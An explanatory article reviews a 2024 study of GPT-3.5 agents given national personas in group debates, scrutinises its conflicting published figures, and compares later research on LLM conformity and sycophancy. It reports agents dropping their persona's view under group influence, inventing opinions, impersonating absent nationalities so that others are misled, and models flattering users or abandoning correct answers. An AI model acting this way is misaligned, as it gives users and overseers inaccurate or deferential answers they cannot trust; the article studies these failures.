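# Conformity, confabulation and impersonation among LLM agents with national personas

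## What did the experiment do, and what was it meant to test?

A large language model can answer questions as a person of a given nationality, but in a group discussion it does not reliably keep that nationality or the opinion that goes with it. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) had groups of five such characters discuss international questions. Some characters gave up their view to fit the group, a few finished with an opinion nobody had voiced, and a few spoke as a different nationality.

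Researchers call such a character a persona, meaning an identity that a model is told to adopt in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. National personas work to some extent. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put survey questions to an Anthropic model. When the prompt asked how someone from China or Russia would reply, the model's answers moved closer to those of respondents from that country, but they could also overshoot into stereotype. On whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% with no country in the prompt and 73.9% with Russia in it, while about 31% of Russians in the survey chose that answer. The literature review in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*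 (2025) also lists mixed results and growing evidence of instability for personas built from personality traits.

Durmus and colleagues questioned their model on its own. In a multi-agent discussion, by contrast, several instances of a model, called agents, take turns adding to a shared transcript, each with its own instructions. Earlier researchers had mostly tried this on mathematics, programming and common-sense reasoning, where a right answer exists. Baltaji and colleagues wanted topics with no right answer, where conflicting views might complement each other.

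In a revised preprint of August 2024, Baltaji and colleagues named two uses for groups of this kind. First, personas could stand in for people in simulations, such as those of a negotiation or a piece of legislation, where human data are hard to get or the topic is too sensitive. Second, to counter cultural bias, a chatbot could run a discussion among diverse personas before answering a user, in the hope of a more perceptive reply. Both uses need agents that keep their identities and persist in their beliefs "in the absence of strong arguments to the contrary". A persona that changes its mind for a good reason has therefore not failed, but the experiment did not measure how good the arguments were.

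### The human experiments behind the predictions

The experiment's predictions came from the work of Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the design. A male college student joined a group of seven to nine and had to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. Everyone else was working with the experimenter, and the student sat next to last, so he heard nearly all the others answer first. On 12 of the 18 rounds, they gave the same wrong answer. Students judging alone were right more than 99% of the time. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that 123 students facing the group went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter of them never did. Increasing the majority beyond three people made little difference, but when one other person answered correctly, students erred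 only a fourth as often.

### The procedure

Every agent was the same model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo (several generations old by 2026), with a different nationality in its prompt. The experiment ran in AutoGen, an open-source framework for conversations among agents. The questions came from GlobalOpinionQA, in which Durmus and colleagues compiled 2,203 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, along with the answers people gave in each country. One question the agents discussed was about opinions of India, with choices from very favourable to very unfavourable.

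In the first phase, Onboarding, agents took on the nationalities for which the dataset had answers to a given question, and each answered it in private. The authors then compared each answer with survey results from the agent's assigned country, using cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the answer becomes rarer among that country's respondents. They removed the agents whose answers did not match.

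Because of this removal step, every persona that reached a discussion had already given an answer in line with its country's polls. The experiment therefore tests whether a persona's answers stay in line with the polls during discussion. It cannot show how well GPT-3.5-Turbo represents Bulgarians or Senegalese in general.

The authors picked five of the remaining agents for the Discussion. A chat manager, itself an agent, chose who spoke next. Any participant could end the conversation, after which the chat manager summarised it and reported a single answer, the group response. The authors acknowledge that agents sometimes made mistakes in summarising replies and producing the group response, and they recommend that people do these tasks in future work.

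The discussions were either debates or collaborations. In a debate, the chat manager's instructions to each agent included the line "You are tasked with defending your perspective" and asked it to counter the others' arguments and supply evidence. In a collaboration, the agents were to work towards a collective decision. The authors wanted to see whether debate instructions would make the personas steadier.

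In the last phase, Reflection, an assistant agent privately asked each participant the same question again. In the paper's appendix, the Reflection prompt includes an instruction to think step by step and the Onboarding prompt does not, so an answer could change between the two phases for reasons unrelated to the group.

### How the authors measured disagreement

To compare groups, the authors needed a number for how divided each one was at the start. They used Shannon entropy, which rises as answers spread more evenly over more options:

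S = −Σ p(o) log₂ p(o)

Here p(o) is the share of the five agents that gave opinion o at Onboarding, and the sum runs over the different opinions in the group. If all five agree, the only share is 1, its logarithm is 0, and S is 0. If four agree and one does not, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2:

S = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8) − (0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72

Five agents can split in only seven ways, each with its own entropy: 0 for unanimity, 0.72 for 4–1, 0.97 for 3–2, 1.37 for 3–1–1, 1.52 for 2–2–1, 1.92 for 2–1–1–1, and 2.32 when every agent has a different answer. For each question, the authors chose a group from whichever available entropy class had the fewest examples so far. The high-entropy classes still had few examples, which the authors attribute to the uneven spread of opinions in GlobalOpinionQA.

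A question with two options can fall only into the three lowest entropy classes, so comparing low and high entropy partly means comparing different kinds of question. Entropy also treats options as unrelated labels, so a split between "very favourable" and "somewhat favourable" counts as the same amount of disagreement as one between "very favourable" and "very unfavourable".

The authors concentrated their analysis of conformity on three configurations, which they called the lone dissenter (4–1), the close call (3–2) and the split opposition (3–1–1). Asch's students had conformed much less when they had an ally, so the authors expected the most conformity in the lone dissenter and the split opposition, where no minority agent has an ally.

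The second half of that prediction is hard to reconcile with Asch's own results. He also tried a dissenter who disagreed with both the majority and the student. When the dissenter's answer was further from the truth than the majority's, the students' errors dropped to 9%, about the same as with a true ally. When it was closer to the truth than the majority's, the majority's effect fell by about a third. Asch concluded that dissent itself made people more independent. These results suggest that a third opinion in the group should relieve some of the pressure, and that split opposition should look milder than lone dissent.

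### Four behaviours, defined by comparing answers

Each agent can give up to three answers: one at Onboarding, one in the Discussion and one at Reflection. The authors identify three of the four behaviours by comparing these answers with each other and with the group's. They find the fourth, impersonation, by searching the transcript for a phrase.

| Behaviour | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
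| Conformity | In discussion the agent voices the group's view; its private answers before and after both differ from that view | Oppose, then favour, then oppose again |
| Peer influence | The Reflection answer differs from the Onboarding answer and matches the group response | Oppose at first, favour at the end, in a group that settled on favour |
| Confabulation | The Reflection answer matches neither the agent's Onboarding answer nor anything an agent said in discussion | "Somewhat unfavourable" at the end, when the agent began with "very favourable" and nobody voiced anything negative |
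| Impersonation | The agent writes "As an X agent", where X is not its assigned nationality | A Nigerian agent writes "As a Russian agent" |

Conformity in this sense means that an agent changes its answer in public but reverts in private. With peer influence, the change persists in the private answer. Peer influence is harder to interpret because these agents gave reasons, whereas Asch's confederates only called out numbers. An agent that ends up agreeing with the group may therefore have responded to an argument rather than to the size of the majority.

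The criterion for confabulation depends on the number of options. With only two, an agent counts as confabulating only if its first answer and the whole discussion favored one option and its final answer was the other. The search for impersonation catches only open declarations, so it would miss an agent that argued from another country's interests without openly claiming that identity. The authors therefore present their count as a minimum.

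Two of the names, confabulation and impersonation, are clinical analogies. Confabulation is a term for the invented memories that some patients with memory disorders report as real, and the authors compare impersonation to behaviour seen in antisocial personality disorder. They describe these as resemblances, and they offer two ordinary explanations for confabulation: a long chat may crowd out the persona prompt, or the model's output may vary at random.

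### A debate about Ukraine

The appendix to Baltaji and colleagues' paper reproduces one full debate, on whether to favour or oppose admitting Ukraine to the European Union in the next ten years. Eleven agents with European personas first answered privately. Eight were in favour, and the French, Hungarian and Italian agents were opposed. The researchers then randomly drew a group with a 4–1 split, in which the Bulgarian, Slovak, Polish and Spanish agents were in favour and the Italian agent was opposed.

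The Bulgarian agent opened by arguing for admission, citing regional stability, trade, security and democratic values. The Italian agent disagreed because of corruption, political instability, the danger of escalation with Russia and existing members' fatigue with enlargement. The Spanish agent then began its turn "As the French agent" and argued for admission, for reasons including strategic importance and European identity. The real French agent was not in the group and had opposed admission in private. A summary then appeared under the Polish agent's name, listing a Bulgarian agent in favour, an Italian agent against and a French agent in favour. The Italian agent ended the debate, and the group response was "favour".

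The Italian agent also answered "favour" at Reflection. It had answered "oppose" twice before, the second time in front of the others, and changed its answer once it was alone, so this is a case of peer influence rather than conformity. It also faced fewer opponents in the discussion than the nominal majority suggests. The Slovak agent never spoke and the Polish agent gave only the summary, so the Italian agent met two speeches against its position, one of them delivered under a false national identity.

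The false flag would mislead anyone who hoped to learn national positions from such a debate. The summary omits Spain and puts France on the side that its own persona had rejected.

The labels in this transcript are unreliable, however. The first version of *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, from May 2024, attributes the same speech to a French agent that belongs to the group and had privately answered "favour", and nothing marks the speech as impersonation. The later version attributes it to the Spanish agent, but its closing list of Reflection answers still names a French agent and no Spanish one. At least one version must misidentify a member of the group, and the transcript alone doesn't show which.

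A debate about India in the May version is a cleaner example. A Nigerian agent spoke first as a Russian agent and later as a Chinese one, and the other agents accepted both identities. The Indian agent thanked the "Russian agent" for its perspective, and a Vietnamese agent replied at length to what the "Chinese agent" had said about border disputes, so a participant that did not exist steered part of the conversation. The authors explain most impersonations as a reaction to the previous message, which had mentioned a nationality from outside the group. That explanation does not fit here, because nobody had mentioned Russia before the Nigerian agent spoke as a Russian agent, or China before it spoke as a Chinese one.

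## What did it find, and which published numbers should be used?

Nearly a third of the agents in debates changed their opinion between the two private answers. Very few confabulated or took on another nationality, according to the revised figures, which are the ones to use. The version of *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* that a workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics published in August 2024 still has the numbers from the May preprint, which are up to 170 times higher. The revised figures are in the preprint posted on 14 August and in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, a poster by Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney for the same workshop.

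### What the versions agree on

In every version, the group response mostly followed the opinions that agents had given privately at Onboarding, and a group was more likely to report an opinion when more of its agents held it. According to the proceedings version, this tendency was weaker in debates than in collaborations, and new opinions emerged most often in the most divided groups.

The revised debate results allow a rough estimate of how often groups followed their majority. If an agent kept its first answer and that answer matched the group's response, the group must have reported that agent's original opinion. On this basis, debates that began with a 4–1 split ended with the majority's opinion in 54% to 64% of cases and with the lone dissenter's in 25% to 31%. These are ranges because some agents changed their answer without matching the group, so the group may or may not have reported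 their original opinion. The dissenter's opinion prevailed somewhat more often than the 20% expected if each agent's opinion were equally likely to prevail.

By the same calculation, the group response differed from the agents' shared opinion in at least 20% of the debates where all five had privately agreed. Some of these cases may be mistakes by the chat manager, but mistakes are unlikely to explain all of them, because about 9% of the agents in unanimous groups privately switched to the answer that the group reported.

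The paper also reports that the initiator, the agent that speaks first, had a disproportionate influence. Groups often converged on its opening opinion, more so in collaborations than in debates. Part of this pattern would appear even if the initiator had no influence, because the first speaker in a 4–1 group usually belongs to the majority.

More surprisingly, initiators often opened the discussion with a different opinion from the one they had given at Onboarding. They knew which nationalities were in the group but had not seen the others' answers, yet they tended to move towards the group's most common opinion. This happened more often in divided groups. The authors conclude that naming the other participants is enough to create peer pressure. But all the agents are the same model, so an initiator with an unusual opinion would also tend to land on the more common one if it just answered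 afresh.

### Two sets of rates

The versions disagree sharply about impersonation and confabulation.

| Behaviour | Setting | Proceedings version | Revised figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation, share of messages | Debate | 3.12% | 0.018% |
| Impersonation, share of messages | Collaboration | 0.26% | 0.5% in the preprint, 0.05% on the poster |
| Confabulation, share of Reflection answers | Debate | 15.59% | 1.1% |
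| Confabulation, share of Reflection answers | Collaboration | 8.85% | 1.64% |

The revised preprint and the poster differ on how often agents impersonated others in collaborations. The rate is one message in 200 in the preprint and one in 2,000 on the poster. The preprint figure is probably missing a zero, because Baltaji and colleagues also write on the poster that debate instructions reduced impersonation "by a factor of 3". One in 2,000 (0.05%) is about 2.8 times the debate rate of 0.018%, while one in 200 would be 28 times that rate.

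The revision also reverses the effect of debate instructions. In the proceedings version, impersonation was twelve times as common in debates as in collaborations, and confabulation was almost twice as common. The authors called this counterintuitive, since the debate prompt told agents to defend their perspective. In the revised figures, both behaviours are rarer in debates. Yet the abstract of the revised preprint still states that debate instructions increase inconstancy, which the revised figures contradict.

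Changes of opinion don't support the abstract's claim either. In the proceedings version, 53% of lone dissenters changed their answer after a debate and 44% after a collaboration, but the revised debate figure is 46%. In unanimous groups, the debate figure fell from 29% to 15% in the revision, which equals the old collaboration figure. Unless the collaboration figures changed as well, agents were about as likely to change their minds under either set of instructions.

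The revised finding that debate reduces impersonation also deserves little weight. A rate of 0.018% is about one message in 5,600. The revised results cover 1,051 debates, so if a typical debate ran to between five and ten messages, that rate amounts to only one or two detected impersonations in total. A threefold difference between such small counts could easily be chance. The counts in both settings are also minimums.

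The authors do not explain why the numbers changed. Neither the poster nor Baltaji's web page, which lists the paper, has a note about it. The number of debates fell from 1,814 to 1,051, so the change went beyond recalculating the rates. Unanimous groups account for more than half of the drop, falling from 796 to 389.

Even without an explanation, the revised figures are preferable because they are later, the authors chose them for the poster, and the table that comes with them is more believable. Of the agents that kept their first answer in unanimous groups, the proceedings table lists only 20% as giving a Reflection answer that matched the group response. That would mean groups in full agreement usually reported an answer other than the one their members agreed on. The revised table gives 87%. The "matched" and "did not match" headings were probably swapped in the earlier table.

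The revised table also fits the revised confabulation rate of 1.1%. An agent that confabulates must have changed its answer, and its new answer will normally differ from the group response. Only about 10% of all agents in the revised debates meet both conditions, so a rate of 15.59% would require many group responses that no agent had voiced.

### Who changed their answer

The table below shows the revised results for debates. The last column is the product of the two before it, and gives the share of all agents in that position that changed their answer and ended up matching the group response. The study calls this share peer influence.

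| Initial split | Agents holding the same view | Debates | Changed their answer | Of those, matched the group response | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 5 | 389 | 14.53% | 59.78% | 9% |
| 4–1 | 1 (lone dissenter) | 226 | 45.95% | 88.24% | 41% |
| 4–1 | 4 | 226 | 31.26% | 67.87% | 21% |
| 3–2 | 2 | 214 | 43.54% | 79.12% | 34% |
| 3–2 | 3 | 214 | 31.30% | 69.23% | 22% |
| 3–1–1 | 1 | 80 | 54.55% | 76.19% | 42% |
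| 3–1–1 | 3 | 80 | 42.37% | 62.00% | 26% |
| 2–2–1 | 1 | 64 | 63.33% | 73.68% | 47% |
| 2–2–1 | 2 | 64 | 50.21% | 66.39% | 33% |
| 2–1–1–1 | 1 | 44 | 64.62% | 70.24% | 45% |
| 2–1–1–1 | 2 | 44 | 59.09% | 69.23% | 41% |
| All different | 1 | 34 | 74.39% | 69.67% | 52% |

Of all lone dissenters, 41% changed to the group response, compared with 42% of the isolated agents in 3–1–1 groups and 52% of agents in groups where everyone had started with a different opinion. Baltaji and colleagues write that being a lone dissenter is the "strongest predictor" of changing one's opinion to align with the majority. This is true only among agents that changed their answer. Lone dissenters did not change especially often, but those that did matched the group response 88% of the time, the highest figure in the table.

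The 88% also depends partly on how many answers a question offered. On a two-option question, a lone dissenter that changes its answer can only adopt the majority's, whereas an isolated agent in a 3–1–1 group always has a third option and can change without joining the majority. This raises the apparent rate of conversion in the 4–1 and 3–2 rows relative to the rows below them.

Having an ally made little difference. In 3–2 groups, 34% of the minority converted, about 6 percentage points fewer than lone dissenters. The percentages are consistent with 144 of 418 agents in the 3–2 minority and 90 of 222 lone dissenters. Treating the agents as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to +14 points, so the data are compatible with no effect. In Asch's experiments, one ally cut people's errors by three quarters. The authors acknowledge this difference and conclude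 that their agents responded to how common each view was in the group, whether or not they had an ally.

A larger share of agents changed their answer when opinions were more varied at the start, rising from 15% in unanimous groups to 74% in groups where all five disagreed. This is the clearest pattern in the table, although only 34 debates began with five different opinions and 44 with a 2–1–1–1 split. Those debates also needed questions with more options, where an agent that hesitates between neighbouring answers can easily switch.

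In unanimous groups, 14.53% of agents changed their answer even though nobody disagreed with them at the start, so some change happens without an opposing majority. The difference between this figure and the 46% for lone dissenters can't all be attributed to peer influence, because GPT-3.5-Turbo probably answers more consistently on questions where all five agents agree. The four majority members in the lone dissenters' 4–1 debates are a fairer comparison, since they faced the same questions. Of these, 31% changed their answer, about 15 points less than the lone dissenters. Even that gap may not measure peer influence, because a lone dissenter starts with an answer the model gives less often.

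### A column that is probably mislabelled

The results on peer influence depend only on the private answers and the group response. Conformity is harder to estimate because it also depends on what an agent voiced in the discussion. It is reported in the column headed T ≠ R, where T is the voiced opinion and R is the Reflection answer. The value is 0.84 for agents that kept their first answer in unanimous groups.

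Read literally, this means that 84% of these agents voiced an opinion that all five had privately rejected, then returned to their original answer. Yet 87% of the same agents were in groups whose final response was that original answer. It is hard to see how groups could so often report an opinion that most of their members had not voiced. If the heading should be T = R, the result makes sense, because 84% would have voiced their private opinion and 16% something else, which is close to the 13% whose group reported a different answer.

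Silent agents could explain the 84% figure instead, but only if the authors counted an agent that never spoke as having voiced a different view, and if hardly any agent apart from the initiator stated an opinion. The Slovak agent in the Ukraine debate, for example, said nothing, but at least one of the five agents in each debate always speaks, because someone has to start.

The same oddity appears in the proceedings version, where the value for unanimous groups is 0.71 in debates and 0.80 in collaborations. That version follows the heading as printed and reports that peer pressure in debates peaked in 3–1–1 groups, at 0.64, although the figure for unanimous groups was higher. These patterns suggest that the heading is reversed, but the authors have not confirmed this.

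The choice of reading matters a lot. The next table shows the share of all agents in each position that voiced a different opinion in the discussion and then returned to their first answer.

| Position at the start | Kept their first answer | Value in the column | Voiced another view, then returned: heading as published | The same, heading reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous group | 85% | 0.84 | 72% | 14% |
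| Lone dissenter, 4–1 | 54% | 0.73 | 39% | 15% |
| Minority, 3–2 | 56% | 0.72 | 41% | 16% |
| Isolated agent, 3–1–1 | 45% | 0.61 | 28% | 18% |
| All different | 26% | 0.45 | 12% | 14% |

These figures are upper limits for conformity, because a conforming agent must also voice the group's opinion while its private answer differs from the group's. Only 29% of lone dissenters both kept their first answer and disagreed with the group response, so at most 29% of them conformed with the heading as published, or 15% with it reversed.

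With the heading reversed, the share is also nearly the same everywhere. Agents in unanimous groups voiced another opinion and then returned to their own about as often as lone dissenters did, although no majority had opposed them at the start. Among agents that ended with their first answer, the rate rises with disagreement, from 16% in unanimous groups to 27% among lone dissenters and 55% where everyone differed. But the 55% figure covers few agents, because three-quarters of the agents in those groups changed their answer for good.

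The authors suggest that asking agents again in private can counteract some of the majority's pressure and make the output more representative. If the heading is reversed, the benefit for lone dissenters is modest. Between 39% and 48% of them voiced their original opinion in the discussion and 54% gave it at Reflection, so asking again in private would recover the original view of roughly 6% to 15%, while 41% would still give the group's answer.

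## Was it peer pressure, and is it the same thing as sycophancy?

Agents changed their answers after a group discussion, but the experiment cannot show that peer pressure was the cause, because Baltaji and colleagues report no run in which the same agents answered twice without a discussion in between. Researchers who later added this control found that models often change an answer without a group, and that other agents' answers shift them further. Sycophancy overlaps with this behaviour but is not the same, and there is little evidence that the two have a common cause.

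An agent can change its first answer without any social pressure. The answer may be unstable, so the agent would have changed it anyway if asked again. The agent may be reacting to the other answers in its prompt, regardless of who wrote them. Or another agent may have given it a good reason to change.

Baltaji and colleagues suggest something close to a text effect. They write that the other speakers are just parts of the prompt to the model, and that nothing clearly separates the chat from the role the model has to play. Each opinion in the chat would then influence the next answer roughly in proportion to how often it appears. This would explain why having an ally made so little difference. It also makes "peer pressure" a less fitting term, because it implies an agent with its own view facing a group.

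### The speaker who changed before anyone spoke

Initiators that opened with a new opinion had read no arguments and no other answers, so neither persuasion nor repeated answers can explain the change. The only difference was the prompt, which now listed the other nationalities and gave instructions for a debate or a collaboration. The list of countries may have created peer pressure, as Baltaji and colleagues conclude, but its wording could also have made some positions more likely to come up without any such pressure.

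Unstable answers would explain why the change was more common in divided groups, since a question that divides five personas run on the same model is probably one the model answers inconsistently. Initiators also changed less often before debates than before collaborations, although both prompts named the participants, so the wording of the instructions matters too. The paper doesn't report a direct test, such as giving the initiator the same prompt with the names removed or with the names of countries that lean the other way.

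### How often do models change their answers anyway?

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment and adds the control it lacked. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. For 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions: with no information about the others (the control), with the others' answers, and with their answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 agent-question pairs.

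When asked again without seeing their peers' answers, the agents changed their answer in 36.98% of pairs. This rate is the re-ask baseline. In 29.30% of the 3,277 pairs where the answer stayed the same, the agent switched to a peer's answer when it could see what the peers had chosen. Peers therefore had an effect of their own, but a simple before-and-after comparison would have exaggerated it, because more than half of the changes made after seeing peers' answers came from agents that also changed without seeing them. Even the 29.30% probably includes some noise, since an agent that kept its answer in one re-ask might have changed it in another.

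Models differ in how often they change their answers without seeing their peers'. On the same test, this baseline was 11.91% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.07% for Qwen3-Plus, and Qwen3-Plus changed less often (47.83%) when it could see its peers' answers. The prompt's wording also matters. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The original experiment added an instruction to think step by step only at Reflection, which is at least as big a change in wording as the one from "answer again" to "reconsider".

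So we can't use another model's baseline for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Among lone dissenters, 46% changed their answer after a debate. A baseline like GPT-4o's 37% would account for most of that change, while one like DeepSeek's 12% would leave most of it to be explained another way. The closest thing to a baseline in the original data comes from unanimous groups, where about 15% of agents changed their answer after a debate and 13% after a collaboration, but those agents had also read a discussion.

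The control is also relevant to confabulation. When Hao and colleagues showed agents their peers' answers, 295 of the 5,200 second answers were new ones that no peer had given. When they also showed the peers' reasoning, the number was 38, or 0.7%. The revised rate of confabulation in debates is 1.1%, or about 58 of some 5,255 Reflection answers. The GPT-4o agents had no national persona and no long chat, so answers of this kind can arise without either. The comparison is loose, because MMLU-Pro offers more options than most opinion questions and a peer's reasoning may mention options that the peer rejects. Still, ordinary variation, which Baltaji and colleagues list as a possible cause, seems enough to explain a rate this low.

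Rates can be much higher. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) ran a free debate among copies of Qwen3.6-27B. After the first round of discussion, 648 agents had the right answer. Of these, 414 then switched to an answer that no peer had given in that round, and two adopted a peer's answer. Ni and Zou could not explain this pattern.

### A wrong answer that nobody gives

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested whether the speakers matter, using six small open-weight models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters). After a model answered a question, they inserted six lines asserting the wrong option it had rated most likely and asked again. The table shows how often a correct answer became a wrong one.

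| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, with no answer in them | 19.7% |
| "The answer is X", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same sentence from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Named people giving the answer in conversational language | 66.8% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

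Most of the effect remained when the lines had no speaker. Attributing the lines to numbered people weakened the effect on average, although it strengthened it in two of the six models. The expert panel added 12.9 percentage points. Lines with no speaker also corrected 63.1% of wrong answers when they gave the right one.

Repetition doesn't seem to explain the effect either. In a separate test on two of the models, one line with no speaker overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while six identical lines overturned 74.7%. A line from one named speaker overturned 51.3%, and lines from six different speakers overturned 62.7%. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat an asserted answer as evidence and weigh it by how credible its source looks. In another test, labelling the lines as an unrelated random string cut the rate from 97.0% to 52.0%, which fits that reading, although the lines still overturned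 more than half of the correct answers.

This supports the suggestion that the model treats its fellow agents as part of the prompt, but not the idea that each opinion counts strictly in proportion to its frequency. Hao and colleagues showed four invented peer answers to each of a set of GPT-4o agents that had started with a wrong answer. With one correct peer, 14.0% of the agents ended up right, with two, 61.2%, and with three, 89.2%, so the majority had more influence than its share of the answers.

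In another experiment by Hao and colleagues, models adopted a single peer's wrong answer more often when it came with a plausible argument written for that question. The rate rose from 64.4% to 87.0% for GPT-4o, from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. The exact sizes of these increases mean little, because the researchers had picked questions on which GPT-4o was easily swayed, and the answers with arguments were also longer than those without. The national personas gave reasons too, so some of the peer influence among them may have been persuasion.

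### What remains after an agent gives in

Social psychologists distinguish public compliance, where people only say what the group says, from private acceptance, where they come to believe it. The Reflection phase was meant to separate these by asking the agents again in private, while Ni and Zou examined the model's internals instead.

Ni and Zou used questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. To answer "Madrid", a model must first identify Spain, which no one in the conversation mentions. Each agent first answered alone and correctly. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, and the agent answered again. At that point, Ni and Zou used a technique called the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a model's internal activations which words it is ready to produce. They measured how often the unspoken premise ranked among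 the top 100 entries in the model's vocabulary, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated entity. A score of 0 means the premise ranked there no more often than the unrelated entity, and the maximum is 1.

| Model | Gave in, own first answer visible | Premise score of those agents | Gave in, own first answer hidden | Premise score of those agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
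| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Agents in three of the four models often still represented the premise of the answer they had abandoned. Llama's score was a negligible 0.03, but it rose to 0.25 when the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the premise almost vanished in three of the models when a coordinator ordered agents to report a given answer, although nobody had persuaded them.

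Ni and Zou warn that a model can represent a premise without believing it. It may compute "Spain" because the question leads there, whatever answer it then gives. They also strengthened the premise inside agents that had given in. This restored the original answer in up to 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated entity instead. Strengthening the premise had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

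These results complicate both readings of a Reflection answer. An agent that keeps the group's answer in private may still represent the reasons for its first one. An agent that returns to its first answer may have worked it out again rather than held on to it during the discussion. Reflection is also private only in that the prompt says answers are anonymous. The discussion still comes before the question and can affect the answer.

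Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time when it could see its own first answer and 89% of the time when that answer was hidden. The discussion and Reflection prompts that Baltaji and colleagues print don't repeat the agent's Onboarding answer or show whether it stayed in the agent's context. Whether the agent could see that answer might alone have changed their results considerably.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to the national personas, because the controls used questions with correct answers and the agents had no nationality to maintain. A model that knows a fact can return to it, whereas a persona's opinion on India rests on a line in the prompt and whatever the model associates with that country. That opinion might well be easier to change, either through a group's influence or by simply asking again. Hao and colleagues caution that their tasks may not reflect how conformity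 works on subjective questions. The controls show which explanations researchers have to rule out, but they can't supply the missing numbers for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### Agreeing with a user and agreeing with a group

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the person or agent it is talking to at the expense of accuracy or its own earlier answer. Researchers mostly use the word for agreement with users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines it as flattering users and affirming their beliefs. The national debates had no user, only other agents. That difference may be small for the model, because in Ni and Zou's runs with Llama, the peers' statements appeared in the part of the prompt that normally holds the user's messages.

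The two behaviours also differ in what the model gives up. A sycophantic model gives up accuracy on a factual question, whereas the national personas had no correct answer to give up. A persona that conformed gave up an opinion that matched its country's polls, and by the study's definition it had dropped the group's view by Reflection. Yang and colleagues' sycophancy tests counted agreement but included no private answer afterwards, so they could not distinguish conformity from peer influence.

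*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) instead distinguishes by motive, borrowing an older distinction from social psychology. People yield under normative influence to keep the peace, and under informational influence because they are unsure and assume that others know better. The paper treats sycophancy as normative and yielding under uncertainty as informational. Hu and Qu consider most of their effect informational, since a line with no speaker gives the model nobody to get along with. But uncertainty can't explain every case. In *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that InternLM3-8B almost never yielded when it strongly favoured the right answer, while Qwen2.5-7B yielded to forceful group pressure more than 60% of the time even when it was nearly certain.

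Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, extend the word "sycophancy" to agents, defining it as excessive agreement with another agent that puts harmony above the assigned task. By that definition, an agent that gave way without a good reason in the original experiment's debates could count as sycophantic, because its task was to defend its perspective. The same behaviour might not count as sycophancy in the collaborations, where the task was to reach a collective decision and giving way could be part of the job.

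Yao and colleagues ran debates between two or three agents, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, on MMLU-Pro and a test of common-sense reasoning. When the agents disagreed at the start and at least one was right, between 27% and 86% of debates failed to end in unanimous agreement on the right answer. The lowest rate was for two Qwen agents and one Llama agent on MMLU-Pro, and the highest was for a pair of Llama agents on the common-sense test. Another model, GPT-5-mini, scored each agent on how far it echoed the others without reasoning of its own. These scores correlated very strongly with how often an agent abandoned a correct answer (r = 0.902). Part of that correlation follows from the scoring instructions, which describe an agent dropping a correct answer for a peer's wrong one.

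Yielding can also help, because a group can agree on the right answer only if the agents that are wrong give way. When Yao and colleagues instructed agents to be more or less agreeable, the worst groups were usually those in which every agent was highly agreeable. The best often combined an agreeable agent with a stubborn one, although two stubborn agents did best when a Qwen agent debated a Llama agent on the common-sense test. The gains were small. Accuracy for pairs of Qwen agents on that test ranged only from 81.98% to 83.87%. In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, switching to a peer's answer corrected 349 answers and made 295 correct answers wrong.

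### Is there a common cause?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the replies people prefer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of such preference data in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. Preference training has no equally direct way to produce conformity to a group, because people rate replies to a user. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) suggest that it may do so indirectly, by rewarding deference to whatever is in the context, a habit that may then extend to groups.

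Recent evidence makes preference training a less likely cause of either sycophancy or giving in to peers. Yang and colleagues used three measures of sycophancy to test three open models after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the previous stage, in which models learn from example conversations. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested group pressure by comparing models that had only learned to predict text with their fully trained versions. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the untuned models gave in to wrong peers at least as often as the fully trained ones.

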